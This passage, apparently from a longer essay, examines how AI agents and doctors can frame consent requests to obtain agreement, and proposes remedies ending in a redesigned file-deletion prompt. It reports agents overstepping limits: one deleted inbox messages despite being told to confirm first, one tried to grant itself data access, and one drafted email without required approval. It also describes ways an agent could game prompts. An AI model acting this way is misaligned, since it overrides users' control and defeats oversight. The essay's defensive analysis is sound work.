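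People making medical choices seem to react much the same way whether they see both the positive and negative figures or only the positive ones. *Differences in Simulated Doctor and Patient Medical Decision Making* found that people leaned towards surgery whether they saw both survival and death rates or survival rates alone. *Communicating treatment risks and benefits to cancer patients*, a review, describes a trial with a similar pattern. People who saw only the negative wording found a more toxic but more effective treatment less desirable than people who saw the positive wording or both. Showing both figures might therefore change few decisions at a hospital that now gives only survival rates, but could lead more patients to accept the harsher treatment at one that gives only death rates.

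A chart may help, depending on its design. When Gamliel and Kreiner coloured only the passes or only the failures, people who saw the chart were almost as easy to sway as people who read one figure (a gap of 0.94 against 1.08). In another experiment, the text mentioned both passing and failing, and a pie chart coloured both. The gap was then −0.25, statistically indistinguishable from zero, but only 74 people saw those charts, so the true gap could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.7 to 0.2.

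Readers may not welcome the longer version, which includes both framings. *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments* reports that when the European Food Safety Authority tested statements about uncertainty, no focus group had a majority that preferred both framings together.

A stricter rule, based on Chwang's remedy for framing effects, accepts a yes only if the user would also say yes to other wordings of the question. Nobody can try every wording, but an asker could use two and treat anything short of two yeses as a no. This is the opposite of asking repeatedly until the user agrees, where one yes overrides every earlier no. Suppose that each time she is asked, a user approves 90% of the acts she wants and 20% of those she doesn't. If her two answers are independent, she will approve 81% of the wanted acts twice, but only 4% of the unwanted ones.

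Her answers probably won't be independent. Someone who remembers her first answer may repeat it to be consistent, and someone who isn't reading will click "allow" twice. The test works best when the asker doesn't pick the wordings. Take the earlier surgeon with ten equally informative descriptions of an operation. Half of his patients would agree under nine of them, and the other half under only one. If a computer picks two descriptions at random and requires a yes to both, 80% of the first group pass and nobody in the second group does. A surgeon who could choose for himself might follow "90% survive" with "nine in ten come through it", which is so similar that a second yes adds very little.

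The drawback is that many people fail. In McNeil and colleagues' cancer experiment, 82% chose surgery after reading survival figures and 56% after reading death figures, so between 38% and 56% would have chosen it both times. If a patient's answer changes, a surgeon would do better to talk with them longer than to treat the change as a refusal. In *Framing effect debiasing in medical decision making* (2008), Almashat, Ayotte and colleagues had some of their 102 students list the advantages and disadvantages of each treatment before choosing. Wording affected the other students in two of three imaginary cases, but in those two cases it had no detectable effect on the students who made lists. The study was small, but the method takes little effort and doesn't require anyone to find a neutral wording.

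### The facts

Even if an agent can't choose the wording of a consent request, it may still leave facts out. Hossain and colleagues therefore take the facts in the approval prompt from a separate program, not from the agent. The program records every command the agent issues and what each one did. It also tracks where files came from, so if the agent reads raw invoice rows and then writes a report, the report counts as derived from those rows, whatever the agent calls it.

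They also tested the monitor without human reviewers, and it detected 89.2% of 120 violations. A reviewer who trusted the screen would have had no warning of the 13 that the monitor missed. When it blocked actions as well as flagging them, the rate at which one agent carried out unsafe actions fell from 43.3% to 5.0%, with a small loss of legitimate work. The monitor also errs towards caution. A harmless report can count as derived from the invoices just because the agent had read them, and the version that Hossain and colleagues tested blocked any action whose history was incomplete.

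The facts also have to stay the same between the user's approval and the action. *Guarded Commits* (2026) points out that an approval log may record that someone agreed but not what evidence she reviewed. It proposes storing the approval with the evidence and enforcing the decision when the irreversible command runs. If the folder has grown from 4,000 files to 9,000 since the user said yes, her approval shouldn't cover the extra 5,000.

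None of this helps if the agent can act without approval. Yan recounts how a safety researcher told an agent to "confirm before acting", but it began deleting messages from her inbox and didn't stop when she told it to. In Biometric Update's *A verified user doesn’t give an AI agent unlimited authority*, a product developer describes a test agent that was supposed to file requests for access to company data. When a tester mentioned a deadline, it skipped the request and tried to grant the access itself. He recommends that the system holding the data refuse such attempts by agents, and that risky approvals require something the agent can't supply, such as a biometric check. These controls are independent of the agent, but the company that sells it may also run them, and that company has an interest in users giving approval.

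A complete record is little use to someone who misunderstands it. Doctors can check understanding with teach-back, in which the patient explains the information in her own words and the doctor corrects any mistakes. *The impact of teach-back on patient recall and understanding of discharge information* tested it on emergency patients about to go home. Of those who had an ordinary conversation, 49.0% failed to understand something about their diagnosis, treatment, follow-up appointments or reasons to return, compared with 11.9% of those who also did teach-back. The gap was smaller at the follow-up, when the figures were 53.1% and 34.1%.

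Those patients weren't consenting to anything. *Utilizing the “teach-back” method to improve surgical informed consent and shared decision-making* reports that interactive methods, particularly those with feedback or teach-back, seem to work best for consent before surgery, but it finds few studies of teach-back in that setting. One of them, by Seely, Higgs and colleagues (2022), used a role-played conversation about gallbladder removal.

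Teach-back added an average of 1 minute 39 seconds to a conversation of just over three minutes. That is little extra time before an operation, but 100 such checks would take an agent's user two and three-quarter hours. In a 2021 survey, only 17% of trainee doctors in internal medicine said they routinely asked patients to explain their discharge plans. An asker could also game the check by asking the patient to explain only the benefits and not the risks. A patient who passes may still be responding to the wording, since someone can understand that 10% die and still feel better hearing that 90% survive.

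### The moment and the number of requests

A limit on repeated requests gives the asker fewer chances to get a yes. In the earlier example, where the respondent has a 20% chance of agreeing each time, allowing two requests instead of five cuts the chance of at least one yes from 67% to 36%.

The hard part is defining what counts as a repeated request. An agent that asks to delete a folder, then to "archive and remove" it, then to "reclaim its space" has asked for the same thing three times. So a refusal should cover the result, not just the command. That would sometimes block a reasonable request, for instance if a backup has finished since the user refused. An exception could let the agent ask again when an important fact has changed, provided that it states in the prompt what changed and that the user refused before.

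A limit also makes timing matter more. One request at a moment when she would agree half the time is worth slightly more to the asker than three requests at ordinary moments. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) warns that frequent or time-pressured requests can make reviews worse. It describes a design in which developers specify in advance which actions need review and separate software enforces the checkpoints. This keeps the agent from skipping a checkpoint or asking about those actions only when it suits its own ends.

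A cooling-off period delays the act so that the respondent can reconsider. People seem easier to steer when they are rushed. Kreiner and Gamliel, in *The Effect of Speed–Accuracy Trade-Off on Attribute-Framing Bias*, found in three experiments that positive and negative wording had more influence on people who had to answer quickly. But the experiments didn't test a cooling-off period, and people may not use the extra time to think.

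The effect of a delay depends on whether silence confirms or cancels the original yes. Suppose users approve 100 deletions but really want only 80 of them, and a quarter of the users reconsider the next day and get it right. If silence confirms the yes, the delay stops 5 of the 20 unwanted deletions and none of the wanted ones. If silence cancels it, the delay stops all 20 unwanted deletions but also 60 of the wanted ones. Treating silence as a no makes sense only when a mistaken yes is much worse than a mistaken no.

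If the user has to approve a whole plan at once, the asker can't get consent in instalments. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* describes ACE, a research system that replaces step-by-step prompts with a single decision about a plan. But a user who approves a high-level plan can't catch a low-level mistake, as *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out. She might agree to delete exports more than a year old and never see that the command uses the wrong year. An agent could also propose a plan as vague as "free up disk space", which covers almost anything. To prevent this, the plan has to name the files and the effects, and the agent has to ask again before it does anything outside the plan. Agents often discover what a task involves only as they go, so this rule could bring back many of the prompts that plan approval was meant to replace.

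### The effort of each answer

The asker can make yes and no equally easy to choose by giving both options the same size, colour and number of clicks, and by preselecting neither. Making refusal easier than agreeing would also steer people.

A consent prompt can favor agreement even when its buttons look equal. Many agents offer an "always allow" option, and each click on it widens what the agent may do without asking. If there is no matching "never" option, users can stop the questions only by agreeing. A fairer prompt would offer both options and let both expire, so that a hasty choice isn't permanent.

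A request that allows only yes or no can also force a bad answer. A user who wants to delete 3,900 of the 4,000 files has to approve a deletion that goes too far or refuse one that she mostly wants. LangChain, a toolkit for building agents, lets developers give users a third option, which is to edit the action. Amazon's Bedrock Agents has a similar feature, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*. Editing takes longer, and an agent could exploit it by asking for far more than it needs, so that the user trims the request to the action the agent had planned all along.

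### After the yes

A gamed yes does less damage if the user can undo the act. In the earlier example, where she lost two points for each bad act, she gained 0.38 per request with version A of the prompt and only 0.10 with version B, which got more yeses. If she can reverse a bad act and loses only half a point to the trouble of doing so, her gain rises to 0.50 with version A and 0.46 with version B, so the choice of prompt hardly matters.

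This assumes that she notices the mistake in time. An asker could make the undo button hard to find, or use it as an excuse to stop asking. Some acts also can't be undone. A user can stop an agent from reading more of her messages, but she can't make a recipient forget the messages the agent has already sent. If an agent does something irreversible before asking, *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* calls the exchange "notification rather than control".

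Many proposed systems don't clearly let users withdraw consent. *How Agents Ask for Permission*, a 2026 survey by Michael and Roesner, examined 21 proposals and five commercial agents. Only six of the proposals clearly let users change or revoke a permission later, and two of those allow it only between sessions. Two other proposals turn a user's answers into lasting rules that she can't reverse. None of the 21 combined low user effort with formally defined rules and predictable enforcement.

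The commercial agents, which the researchers tried mostly in May and June 2026, were generally better at letting users change their minds. One exception was Anthropic's desktop agent, Claude Cowork. Once a user had allowed it to delete files in a folder, she couldn't revoke that permission within the app. A new session started without the permission, but contrary to a warning on the request, the old session kept it and could use it again if she reopened that session.

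Other agents didn't always ask, and even a well-designed prompt doesn't protect users if the agent can decide it isn't needed. Anthropic's Claude chatbot created an email draft without asking, even though its "Needs approval" setting was on. The researchers reproduced this at least three times and reported it to Anthropic in July. In its ordinary chat mode, OpenAI's ChatGPT asked for approval of every action covered by a permission, but the researchers found no way to set permissions in agent mode, which controls a remote browser. These products change quickly and may behave differently now.

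### Rewriting a request to delete files

Suppose the user from the first section has told her agent to free up some disk space, and it finds the "old exports" folder. Here is a slanted request:

> **Your disk will be full tonight**
>
> Clean up old exports to keep working without interruption?
>
> Buttons: **Clean up now** (highlighted and already selected), Not now
>
> Ticked box: Don't ask again about clean-up

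Everything in it is true. A version that is harder to game might read:

For example, a system told to "free up some disk space" could ask to permanently delete 4,000 files with a request that quotes that instruction, names the folder ("old exports", last opened in March) and links to the files. The request states that deleting them would free 12 GB, but that they can't be recovered because there is no backup. It also states that if the user keeps them, the disk will be full by about 10 p.m. at the current rate, and that emptying the recycling bin would also free 12 GB. The buttons for Delete, Keep, Choose files and Move to another drive all look alike. The request explains that nothing happens unless the user answers, and that a yes covers only these files and expires in one hour.

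| Slanted version | Harder to game | Reason for the change |
|---|---|---|
| "Clean up" | "Permanently delete 4,000 files" | A template supplies the verb and the harness counts the files |
| No mention of her instruction | Her exact words | She can see that she asked for space, not for this deletion |
| Only a vague name for the files | A link to the files | She can check what is in the folder |
| A benefit but no loss | The results of deleting and of keeping | The agent can't choose which half to mention |
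| Silent about backups | "There is no backup" | This is the fact most likely to change her answer |
| The deadline as a headline | The deadline with its basis | It still matters, but she can judge how firm it is |
| One way to free space | The recycling bin as well | Refusing no longer seems to mean a full disk |
| "Clean up now" selected | Four equal buttons | A stray press of a key can't delete anything |
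| "Not now" | "Keep" | "Not now" treats a refusal as permission to ask again |
| All the files or none | "Choose files" and "Move to another drive" | She can allow part of the act or a reversible form of it |
| "Don't ask again" ticked | A yes for these files only, which expires | One answer can't become a standing rule by accident |

The second version is several times as long, so it would be a poor choice for deleting a temporary file the agent created five minutes ago. If every deletion came with this much text, the user would soon stop reading it. Safeguards can also conflict. Moving the files to the recycling bin would make the deletion reversible, but it would free no space until she emptied the bin. A one-day cooling-off period would end too late for a disk that fills up tonight, unless she first empties the bin to free some space.

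This version isn't neutral either. The headline gives the loss but not the 12 GB gained, which comes later, and "permanently" may frighten someone who has no use for the files. A user who refuses might have agreed if the headline had been "Free 12 GB by deleting 4,000 old exports?" with the same facts below it.

### Who should choose the wording?

Defenders of nudging point out that someone has to choose the wording. But that doesn't mean the asker should choose it, or that anyone should base the choice on how many people say yes.

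Users and developers, or patients and doctors, could instead agree on a procedure before anyone knows which requests it will affect. They could test several templates on cases where researchers know which acts people had forbidden, and keep the one that produces the fewest mistakes. They would first have to agree on how many mistaken refusals are worth accepting to prevent one mistaken approval, which is a question of values that experiments can't settle. Or they could pick a template at random, which is harder to rig but more arbitrary. In the disease problem, a coin toss between the two wordings would decide the answer for at least half of the students.

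By following a procedure, an asker could answer the complaint that they rigged the question, but people's answers would still depend on the wording. Chwang imagines two patients who would both refuse an operation after reading the death rate and both agree to it after seeing a pie chart. If only one of them really wants the operation, no single template can be right for both.

He also considers the objection that every remedy introduces its own bias. However the request is worded, a patient told to think like a scientist might agree, and one told to think like an insurance agent might refuse. He replies that there is no evidence of this yet, and that doctors need to remove only the most important framing effects, just as they explain a drug's main risks without teaching patients chemistry. That standard is reasonable for an agreed procedure too, but people would still have to consent to the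 procedure, and someone would have to word that request. A company has a strong interest in the result and can afford to send experts, while each user has little reason to take part, so the procedure could favour the asker unless someone represents the users.

A patient might say yes to one template and no to another. A fair procedure can ensure that nobody chose the template to get her yes, but it can't show which answer she would stand by. So if there is time, her surgeon still has a reason to tell her about the other wording and ask whether it changes her mind.
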